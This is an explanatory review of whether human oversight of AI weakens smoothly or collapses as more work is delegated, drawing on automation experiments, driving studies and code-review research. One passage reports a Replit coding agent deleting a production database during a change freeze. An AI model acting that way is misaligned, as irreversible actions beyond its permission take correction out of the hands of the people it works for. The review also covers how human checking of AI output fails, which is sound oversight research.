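# Does human oversight of AI decline gradually or collapse at a threshold as more work is delegated?

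## What would it mean for human oversight to decline smoothly or to collapse?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to find an AI system's errors and stop or correct them before they cause harm. For example, a programmer reads a line of code a tool has proposed, an editor reviews a machine-written report, or an operator watches an agent (an AI system that takes actions toward a goal its user has set) and stops it if it goes wrong. As AI systems have improved, people have handed them larger pieces of work and checked that work less often. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) traces this concern to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it.

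Few researchers dispute that people can lose something when they move from doing a task to supervising it, but it is much less clear how that loss grows as more work is delegated. Oversight might weaken a little with every increase in delegation, or it might hold up well and then fail at some particular point. The natural measure for telling these apart is the catch rate, the share of errors that people find and correct in time. The catch rate reflects oversight capacity, which is the ability of a person or team to find and correct errors before they cause harm.

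### Suggestion, drafting and execution

A programmer at an online shop needs code to delete expired discount codes from a database. A coding assistant could make a suggestion, proposing something small that the person chooses whether to use while doing the work. For example, the programmer starts typing the line that compares each discount's expiry date with today's date, and the assistant offers the rest. In drafting, the AI produces a complete piece of work that has no outside effect until a person accepts it. The assistant now writes the whole clean-up job, 400 lines across six files, and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the project. In execution, the AI takes actions that change files, accounts or the world, with approval beforehand, with someone watching, or with neither. The assistant now deploys the clean-up job and runs it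 on the live database.

Now suppose the assistant gets the comparison backwards, so that the job deletes the valid codes and keeps the expired ones. The mistake is one character long in every case. If the assistant makes a suggestion, the mistake appears at the programmer's cursor. If it opens a pull request, a reviewer has to find the wrong character among 400 lines they did not write. If it has already run the job, the customers' codes are gone before anyone reads the change.

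These cases differ in their delegation level, which is how much an AI does between one point of human involvement and the next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe autonomy in nearly the same terms in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an analysis of 695 documented incidents. They treat it as a property of a system's deployment and argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations. The shop's assistant fits that description, since one model could do all three jobs.

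Human factors researchers still use a ten-level scale of automation associated with Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, the person does everything. On the next levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level six, it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level seven up, it acts first, and at the highest levels it may not report what it did.

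A machine can do much of one part of a task and none of another, which a single ladder doesn't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the shop, gathering means reading the existing code and the database layout, analysing means working out how the shop stores its dates, choosing means picking a change, and carrying out means running it. The stages matter here partly because some experiments hint at a boundary between analysis and action, past which people cope worse when automation fails.

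The three delegation levels map onto the older schemes roughly as follows.

| Delegation level | In the shop | Sheridan and Verplank's scale | Stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Completes one line | Levels 2 to 4 | The AI gathers, analyses and proposes for one small step; the person chooses and acts |
| Drafting | Writes the whole clean-up job | About level 4 | The AI gathers, analyses and chooses for the whole piece; the person decides whether to release it |
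| Execution | Deploys the job and runs it | Level 5 with approval beforehand, level 6 with a watcher who can veto, levels 7 to 10 with neither | The AI covers all four stages |

The older schemes fit only loosely, mainly because they rank who decides and who acts but leave out the size of the task. A one-line completion and a 400-line draft can both sit at level four, since in each case the computer recommends and the person decides, but checking them is very different work. Endsley's account of automation can accommodate this difference, because its definition of "more automation" includes longer durations and longer sequences of tasks, as well as higher levels and more functions.

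### Looking, seeing and acting

A person catches an error only by looking at the work, recognising the error in it, and still being able to do something about it. That gives a simple decomposition:

catch rate = P(the person looks) × P(sees the error, given a look) × P(can still act, given that the person sees it)

This is an accounting device for this question, not an established model. It does not assume that the three things are independent, because each probability applies only to errors for which the previous step succeeded. "Seeing" means recognising the error as an error, so a reviewer who reads the reversed comparison without noticing that it is reversed has looked but not seen. "Can still act" covers whether the reviewer has the time, authority and skill to act, and whether what has happened can be undone.

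Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant makes 100 errors. Reviewers look at the work containing 90 of them, recognise 60% of those (54), and correct 95% of the ones they recognise (about 51). The catch rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.51. If the assistant instead takes an irreversible action before review, such as running each clean-up immediately on a database that has no backup, reviewers still look at 90 errors and recognise 54, but they can correct none. The catch rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0 = 0. Measuring only the reviewers' attention would not reveal the problem. Better training would not fix it, because raising the recognition rate from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the product at zero.

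The catch rate drops to zero for each such action, but a company's overall catch rate may still change gradually. If one error in ten comes from an irreversible action and reviewers catch the rest at the old rate, the overall rate is 0.46. If half of errors do, it is 0.26. If a company moved its tasks to immediate execution one at a time, its overall rate would decline gradually, even though the rate for each task dropped straight to zero.

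The clearest difference between real cases is whether anyone could still act. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of it only afterwards. They contrast this with a two-hour conversation in February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love to a journalist, who could close the window.

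Three older terms describe how overseers come to look less or see less. Complacency is the habit of checking a machine too seldom because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of their own checking and judgement. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* repeats Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what is likely to happen next. People lose situation awareness when their picture of the system no longer matches the system.

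These do not match looking, seeing and acting one to one. Slides on the website of the US National Academies link complacency to people who stop monitoring and so miss a failure, and poor understanding of the automation to people who intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. Loss of situation awareness can therefore damage all three. Automation bias is harder to place. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka separates omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where people follow the aid's wrong instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. A commission error could come from never consulting the other instruments, which is a failure to look, or from reading them and discounting what they show, which is a failure to see as defined above. Skitka designed several of the report's studies to tell these explanations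 apart.

In the report's opening experiment, 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and some without. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain this very well. Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

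Every student had a working button and up to ten seconds to press it when a gauge went into the red. Most of the loss therefore probably came from not looking at the gauge or not noticing that it was in the red, but a count of missed events can't distinguish between the two. The experiment also can't show the shape of the decline, because it only compared having an aid with having none, and two points are consistent with a straight line, a kinked line or a sudden drop.

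### Four shapes

Distinguishing a smooth decline from a collapse requires a measure of delegation that can vary in small increments. If the horizontal axis has only three positions (suggestion, drafting and execution), every change is a step and "gradual" has no clear meaning. The ten-level scale does not solve this, because a ranking does not fix how far apart its levels are. Suitable measures include the minutes between human checks, the number of steps an agent takes between checks, and the number of lines in a change. Endsley's longer durations and longer task sequences are also measures of this kind. Some controls are switches, such as a setting that lets an agent act without asking each time, but the share of actions that the setting covers can still vary.

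The table uses minutes between checks. All of its numbers are invented. The last row shows what happens when a team goes back to 20 minutes after some months at 40.

| Minutes between checks | Smooth decline | Kink | Jump | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 31 | 0.695 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
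| 40 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Back to 20 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 |

In a smooth decline, each small increase in delegation lowers the catch rate slightly, by about as much as the previous increase did. The curve need not be straight and may steepen, as long as it has no corner or break.

A kink is a point where the catch rate starts to fall faster without jumping. The curve is nearly flat up to 30 minutes and then falls twenty times as fast, but just past 30 minutes the catch rate is only slightly lower. This might happen if reviewers could keep half an hour of an agent's work in mind and lost track of a little more with each additional minute.

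A jump is a sudden change in the catch rate itself for a very small change in delegation. The curve is level on either side of a sharp drop, and in the table the catch rate falls from 0.78 to 0.30 with one extra minute. An agent whose irreversible step comes 31 minutes into the job could produce this, because a check at 30 minutes comes before the step and a check at 31 comes too late for any error in it. In practice, a jump can be hard to distinguish from a very steep smooth curve, because measurements taken only at 30 and 40 minutes would look the same for both.

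A tipping point is a point past which a decline feeds on itself and may not reverse when delegation is reduced. Reviewers who check less often get less practice and find fewer errors, which leads them to conclude that the AI makes few errors and to check even less. Showing a tipping point requires two curves, an upper one for a team as it delegates more and a lower one for the same team as it delegates less. Only the last row provides this comparison. The results up to 40 minutes would also fit a steep but smooth decline, but a team that returns to 20 minutes gets 0.35, compared with 0.78 before. A study that only increases delegation therefore cannot establish a tipping point.

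The difference matters in practice because a team facing a smooth decline can accept less oversight in exchange for other benefits, and may be right to do so. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 tasks and people catch 80% of them, so two get through. A newer system makes four errors, and people, who now check it less, catch 60%, so only 1.6 get through on average, a better outcome despite the lower catch rate. Skitka's students similarly missed more events of one kind but performed better overall. When the decline is smooth, a team can look for the best level of oversight, and if it chooses badly, it can make a small correction without losing much.

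A jump does not allow this kind of adjustment. Readings of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 look reassuring but give no warning of the 0.30 one minute further on. The team has to work out from the structure of the task where the irreversible step lies, and keep its checks well short of it. An early limit is even more important with a tipping point, because going back does not restore what the team has lost.

Even a smooth decline in oversight gives warning only if people measure it, because their own sense of how well they are overseeing a system is unreliable. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley also cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent. To see a decline coming,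 a team would have to count the errors its reviewers miss at several levels of delegation, for instance by planting known errors.

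## What did experiments with increasing automation in cockpits and control rooms find?

Human factors researchers have run roughly this kind of test since the early 1990s, using simulated cockpits, control rooms and air traffic displays. They give groups of people different amounts of automation, let it work well for a while, and then make it fail. They rank the systems by degree of automation, which is higher if a system covers later stages of Parasuraman and colleagues' model or does more within a stage. Their main measure of harm is return-to-manual performance, or how well people do the task after the automation fails.

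Most of this work tests the expectation that more automation helps people while it works and hurts them more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, their 2020 reply to critics. One of their examples is a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but leave them in more trouble when it makes a mistake. Three of these researchers and another colleague had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

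### Eighteen experiments

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts could not average them in the usual way. Instead, they used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. For each experiment, they compared every pair of conditions and counted a pair as tied unless the two results differed significantly. Tau is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the better result, minus the number in which it had the worse one, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A tau of +1 means that every step up in automation improved the result, −1 means that every step worsened it, and 0 means no overall direction. The meta-analysts then averaged the taus across experiments.

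| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task, return to manual | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Side task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Side task, return to manual | 3 | 0 | |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit of more automation is by far the best-supported result, with a positive tau in 12 of 16 experiments. The evidence for the costs is weaker. Return-to-manual performance fell with more automation in five of nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five of 11, did not change in four and rose in two, and the average effect was barely significant on a one-tailed test. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports one of the two experiments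 in which awareness rose. Its taus were +0.60 for awareness and +0.80 for workload, both in the opposite direction to the prediction.

Tau measures how consistently a result moves in one direction, not how far. An experiment with two conditions can produce only −1, 0 or +1, and a fall of two percentage points counts the same as a fall of fifty if both are significant. An average of −0.34 therefore does not mean people did a third worse.

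Return-to-manual performance also covers only part of the catch rate. The meta-analysts defined it as performance after the automation broke down completely and people had to take the task back. People who know that a system has stopped don't have to detect the problem, so the measure only covers whether they can still do the work. When an AI returns a plausible wrong answer, people have to check it and notice the error. The meta-analysts counted errors of that kind, such as following bad advice, as signs of poor situation awareness, so the weaker situation-awareness row of the table is probably more relevant to most AI tools.

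Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) reports one of the experiments behind both rows. People did a navigation task under several levels of control, with advice from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Then the expert system failed. People took longer to reach decisions where their situation awareness was low. The meta-analysts' tau for this experiment is −0.84 for both awareness and return to manual. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who watch a machine reach a decision take in less than people who reach it themselves. The loss varied greatly with the level of control, and later researchers often cited the experiment in favour of intermediate levels of automation.

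### A simulated space capsule

A later experiment is detailed enough to show where along the ranking people lost something. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, put 56 engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran automatically until a malfunction, such as a leaking valve or a faulty sensor, affected its oxygen or nitrogen supply. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected supply by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

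The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The other three each had a different aid: a diagnosis aid, which named the fault; an advice aid, which also listed the actions to take; or a full aid, which carried out those actions once the student agreed. The students had trained in a long session on an earlier day, and the researchers warned them explicitly that the aid could be wrong. The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

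| | No aid | Diagnosis aid | Advice aid | Full aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses of ordinary faults, middle blocks | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Time to order the right repair | slower | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | longer | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who did not fall for the wrong diagnosis | 13 of 14 (no aid to mislead them) | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
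| Control by hand, last block compared with first | not compared | better | better | slightly worse |

On ordinary faults, every aid helped and the full aid helped most. When the diagnosis was wrong, nearly half of the students with an aid followed it, and the kind of aid made no significant difference. If oversight drops sharply in this series, it does so between no aid and the first one, well before any machine chooses an action. The comparison with the unaided group is a little unfair, because those students were not shown a wrong diagnosis. Each student accounts for seven percentage points of a group's rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference among the aids.

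Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to expose it, and the other seven had checked too little. Someone reviewing only a log of opened screens would have judged those 11 students' oversight to be complete. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

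Checking also declined somewhat, depending on how hard it was. Students did 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis. They did 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. On these faults, students with the full aid did significantly fewer of the checks than the other two groups with aids. They mostly read the instruments and skipped the interventions.

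The last row shows how much performance suffered on the return to manual work, and the effect was small. When the aids disappeared in the fifth block, no group had become worse at diagnosing faults. Students who had used the diagnosis or advice aid had become better at keeping the oxygen level within range since the first block, while students who had used the full aid had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues found this difference by comparing the full-aid group with the diagnosis and advice groups combined, and they called the evidence weak. Lack of practice would explain the difference well, since the full aid had handled the manual control for two hours while everyone else practised it.

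### The boundary between analysis and action

The 2014 meta-analysis is also the main source for the claim of a threshold. It singled out the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out actions. In these six, the average tau rose from +0.51 to +0.68 for routine performance and fell from −0.34 to −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. It concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a system crosses from analysis to choosing actions, and called this a critical boundary.

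The strong correlation (tau of −0.90) is based on little evidence. The meta-analysts looked for the pattern after seeing the data, and they also tested participants' expertise, their training, the number of tasks and the design of the displays, none of which made a difference. Four of the six experiments have no return-to-manual result, so the −0.90 is the average of only two numbers, −0.82 from the space capsule experiment and −1 from Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*. The same three researchers ran both experiments. The other seven return-to-manual results average about −0.17. This difference could mean that the boundary is real, or that two experiments from one laboratory happened to find strong effects.

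When the students in the capsule experiment returned to manual control, the diagnosis and advice groups tied, and the full-aid group did worse than both. The loss therefore appeared when the machine carried out the actions, one step after the boundary between analysing a fault and recommending actions. Comparing the three groups in pairs gives a tau of −2/√6, or −0.82, which is the value in the meta-analysis.

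Even a reliable tau of −0.90 would not show a sudden jump. Catch rates of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 at three levels of automation give a tau of −1 if the differences are significant, and so do catch rates of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.30. The meta-analysts described a steadier decline. Before presenting their results, they sketched a hypothetical curve with a kink, where the harm from failures stays flat up to a high degree of automation and only then grows. Afterwards, they wrote that each step up seems to add some risk, and that no level gives the benefits without drawbacks. They interpreted the boundary as the point where a continuous trade-off gets steeper.

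The proposed explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation. It draws on the generation effect, a finding in memory research that people remember things better when they have produced them than when they have only read them. Operators have to work out the state of the plant before they can choose the next step. When the machine gives them the step, they can skip this work, and they notice what they don't know only when the machine stops.

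Two experiments that Manzey and colleagues review found that an aid's mistakes did more harm when it recommended what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots in a simulator one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, often because they followed it against what they could feel in the aircraft's movement. Wrong advice hurt their performance more when the aid gave recommendations. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions, where bad advice did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific option.

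Other results do not fit this idea well. The students with the advice aid did not have to choose actions, yet their performance did not suffer when they lost the aid. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of capsule, also in Manzey and colleagues' review, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that went ahead unless the operator vetoed it in time. People with the second, more automated aid did better after a breakdown, apparently because they used the waiting time to check its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret, but it suggests that the effect of automation depends on what people do with the time it frees.

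Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared two degrees of automation in a larger test, with 204 students directing simulated air traffic. For half of them, the system highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the system resolved the conflicts by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share they resolved (p = 0.14).

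In this experiment, people got slower, but the catch rate did not detectably fall. A 12-second delay is harmless when there is a minute to spare, but if there are only ten seconds, the aircraft will come too close before anyone responds. A gradual loss of speed could therefore cause a sudden drop in the catch rate in any task with a hard deadline. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, a 2014 report, describes a flight simulation in which pilots responded more slowly to a monitoring task under full automation than when the computer found and identified a target and they kept control of the weapon. Their responses were measured while the automation was working, so the result shows reduced readiness, not that pilots missed a failure.

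The boundary falls in an odd place when applied to AI tools. A program that marks a suspicious line of code is analysing, but a coding assistant that offers a replacement has already chosen an action. Suggestion, drafting and execution all lie beyond the boundary, so crossing it cannot explain differences among them. The step that had a downside for the capsule students, from advising to acting, is closer to the step from drafting to execution.

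### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of these experiments tested students on tasks they had learned in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews worked through realistic procedures with a computerised guidance system at four levels of automation, the lowest of which was manual. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall. Workload did not change, and neither did performance when something in the plant went wrong.

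Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The main one was that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system did not close, and the procedure system kept working and helped the crew deal with it. This is like an AI assistant helping a programmer fix somebody else's bug, rather than a bug the assistant wrote. The lumberjack effect concerns only failures of the automation itself, as does most worry about AI oversight. The objection seems right, so the experiment can't show how crews would cope with bad guidance.

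They also argued that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, which a well-trained operator knows anyway, when it should have tested whether they knew what the readings were at that moment. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so performance under failure couldn't be compared with it. The operators' own ratings did support the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves reported, in the slides of a 2018 talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, that operators felt more out of the loop as automation increased. This effect was statistically clear (p below 0.01), whereas the rise in measured awareness was borderline (p = 0.05). But Endsley's review found that people judge their own awareness badly, so the ratings are not decisive either.

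The slides cover three other simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how well participants handled failures, their awareness or their workload, but most participants were engineers working alone, and they could ignore the system. In another, from 2009, automation took a whole plant from cold start-up to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track, found 17 probable cases against 127 in which the operators were in the loop, and had plant experts examine the 17. They concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The third study tried to classify six scenarios by level of automation from counts of what the automatic devices did, but almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

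In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that little of the evidence comes from professionals. Only four experiments in the meta-analysis did not use students, and only one of those, with air traffic controllers, has a return-to-manual result, with a tau of 0. This is a fair objection to applying the meta-analysis's average to a power station. But their table also leaves out evidence that more automation can hurt professionals' performance. Sarter and Schroeder's professional pilots, tested in a full-scope simulator, did worse with the more automated aid when it was wrong. The table lists them only with a +1 for routine performance, because bad advice did not count as a breakdown.

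Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that paper in answer to David Kaber, a human factors researcher who had defended levels of automation as a design tool. By their account, Kaber accepts that results differ between experiments, but finds the levels useful, thinks designers have nothing better, and wants more detailed versions. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* adds that Kaber also acknowledges conceptual criticisms in his paper, including that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that more detail will not fix a faulty concept. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that gave pilots a strict ranking of automation levels and later dropped it, because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations with no natural order.

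Wickens and colleagues ended their reply by calling it an open question whether the trade-off holds in complex real work, and the evidence does not settle it. To do so, a realistic experiment would have to give experienced crews a system that sometimes gives wrong guidance, at several levels of automation, and count how often they notice. None of the nuclear studies did this.

### Partly automated driving

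Driving is the one setting where researchers have watched large numbers of ordinary people supervise automation, often on real roads. In a level 2 car, the system controls steering and speed in some conditions, while the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared level 2 with manual driving.

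Drivers looked away from the road more when the system was on. The average effect was 0.51 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual conventions, and it appeared both on real roads and in simulators. Drivers also looked less at the mirrors, and more at the instrument panel and at things outside the car unrelated to driving. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had withheld contrary results on this measure. The studies varied a good deal, however, and in one simulator experiment drivers with automation spent longer looking at cues to what the traffic ahead was about to do, so drivers can put some of the freed attention to good use.

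Mental workload did not change overall (an effect of 0.04, not significant), which fits the older finding that watching a machine takes mental effort. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers nevertheless get bored and look elsewhere to keep themselves occupied. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic study, however, students became less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload rose above their own average. Both too much and too little work could harm oversight, in which case workload alone would not be a reliable warning sign.

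Side tasks such as using a phone increased slightly with automation, by 0.28 standard deviations. Most of that increase came from three simulator samples: the effect was 0.76 in simulators but only 0.11 on real roads, where it was not statistically significant. There were also signs of publication bias. People may be more willing to use a phone in a simulator because a crash there can't hurt them.

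For the catch rate, this is good evidence that the chance of looking falls when a driver becomes a supervisor, but it does not show how many hazards drivers missed as a result. Like Skitka's experiment, the meta-analysis compares only two levels of automation, so it cannot show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. The next level up, at which the driver no longer has to watch all the time, would supply a third point, but Vasta and Biondi left it out, partly because they found only one study comparing it with manual driving on real roads.

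## Do people miss more errors in a complete draft than in a suggestion?

People plausibly miss more errors in a complete draft than in a suggestion. A programmer who accepts a suggestion is in the middle of the work and already has some idea of what the next line should do, while someone reviewing a complete draft has to work out what it should do from the brief and the finished text. The evidence is indirect because researchers have mostly studied suggestions and drafts separately, with different people, tasks and errors.

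### Wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, to give the system some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

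Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion wrong. These drops probably overstate the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions may have raised the first figure in each pair above what radiologists would score with no suggestions.

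In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year programming course a tool that completed code one line at a time. The tool occasionally suggested a line that contradicted the student's goal, such as one that lowered a counter the student needed to raise. Students failed this check if they accepted the line and did not immediately change it. Those who accepted more suggestions with the tab key tended to fail more checks (a rank correlation of 0.73). Those who waited longer before acting tended to fail fewer, but this link was weaker (−0.26).

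Part of the 0.73 arises automatically, since a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts the planted lines, while a student who ignores the tool passes every check without reading anything. On average, each student ignored 36 suggestions, kept 18 unchanged, and accepted and then edited another 18. Students who failed a check could still run their code and fix the line later, and those who failed more checks did only slightly worse on the task itself (−0.17).

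The same problem affects any attempt to judge oversight by how often people accept suggestions. An acceptance rate mixes two things:

acceptance rate = P(right) × P(accepts, given right) + P(wrong) × P(accepts, given wrong)

Only the last probability concerns catching errors. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and two programmers each accept 30. Both have an acceptance rate of 30%, even if one accepts none of the wrong suggestions and the other accepts all ten.

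Acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with whether a suggestion is correct. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in industry data that developers tended to accept more suggestions when they and their projects had accepted more in the past, after longer intervals, and in older versions of the programming software. They used such patterns to predict acceptance before a suggestion appeared on the screen, when the developer could not yet have judged it.

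A better measure is how often people reject wrong output, alongside how often they reject right output. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports both. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements that a program checks as it runs, for example that a list is sorted. About half of the assertions they saw were wrong. The programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the right assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not their answer was correct.

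The programmers approved 74% of the right assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. They caught about as many wrong assertions as random guessing would have, but the gap between the two approval rates shows that they could tell right from wrong to some extent and leaned towards approval. Results varied widely between functions. For a function that returned the elements two lists have in common, 92% of programmers approved the right assertion, but only 10% rejected the wrong one, which failed only when an element appeared more than once in the first list. For a function called match_parens, 82% rejected the wrong assertion and 82% rejected the right one, so the rejections don't show that programmers could tell the two apart.

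### Drafts in medicine

Outside software, much of the research on drafts concerns medical notes, scan reports and replies to patients. People may miss errors in these drafts because they don't read the whole text. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals who use generative AI for documentation, and they said they verified about 70% of the drafted content on average. If errors were spread evenly through the text, clinicians would miss nearly a third of them for this reason alone. They would miss fewer if experienced clinicians check the passages most likely to be wrong and skim the rest, which the survey can't rule out.

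Checking can remove most errors of some kinds. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are probably among the easier errors to catch, since they often make no sense in their sentence. According to the same paper, omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

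*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) hints at the same pattern in replies to patients. Clinicians used 132 of 1,570 AI drafts and discarded the rest. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. The used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered (by 8 percentage points), contain another patient's data (2.4 points) or greet the patient by the wrong name (2.3 points). But they were slightly more likely to miss the need for more urgent care (1.1 points) or leave out advice on what to do if things got worse (0.4 points).

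It seems fairly safe to conclude that clinicians filter out obvious errors, but not that they let subtle ones through, because 1.1% of 132 drafts is one or two messages. Clinicians may also have discarded many drafts for reasons unrelated to errors and corrected others before sending them, so some of the 36 errors in the drafts they used may never have reached a patient.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a small pilot, tested this more cleanly by planting errors in some of the simulated AI draft reports it gave radiologists. They worked faster with the drafts than with an ordinary template, and about as accurately. But the comparison used only 30 results with a draft and 29 without, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

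Radiologists seemed to cope better with wrong drafts than with wrong suggestions, the opposite of what one would expect. Both groups could see the scan and form their own view. The experiments differed in many other ways, including the kind of scan, the kind of error and how the researchers scored the answers, so the contrast is weak evidence. But it is still evidence against a simple rule that people oversee suggestions well and drafts badly.

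### Programmers reviewing an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed experiment on drafts. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, and when the AI had done well so far. Some chose to check less, but others realised how little they had checked only when something went wrong.

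The researchers then brought 36 people with at least basic Python skills into a laboratory. Each person completed two rounds of three short tasks, and each task required a single function. A coding agent wrote the function straight into the file. The participant could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent about it before handing it over. This counts as drafting because the code affected nothing else until the participant handed it over.

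Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it over. They couldn't see what the checks contained, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another it had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. In the third it failed the checks visibly, and a comment explained what was wrong.

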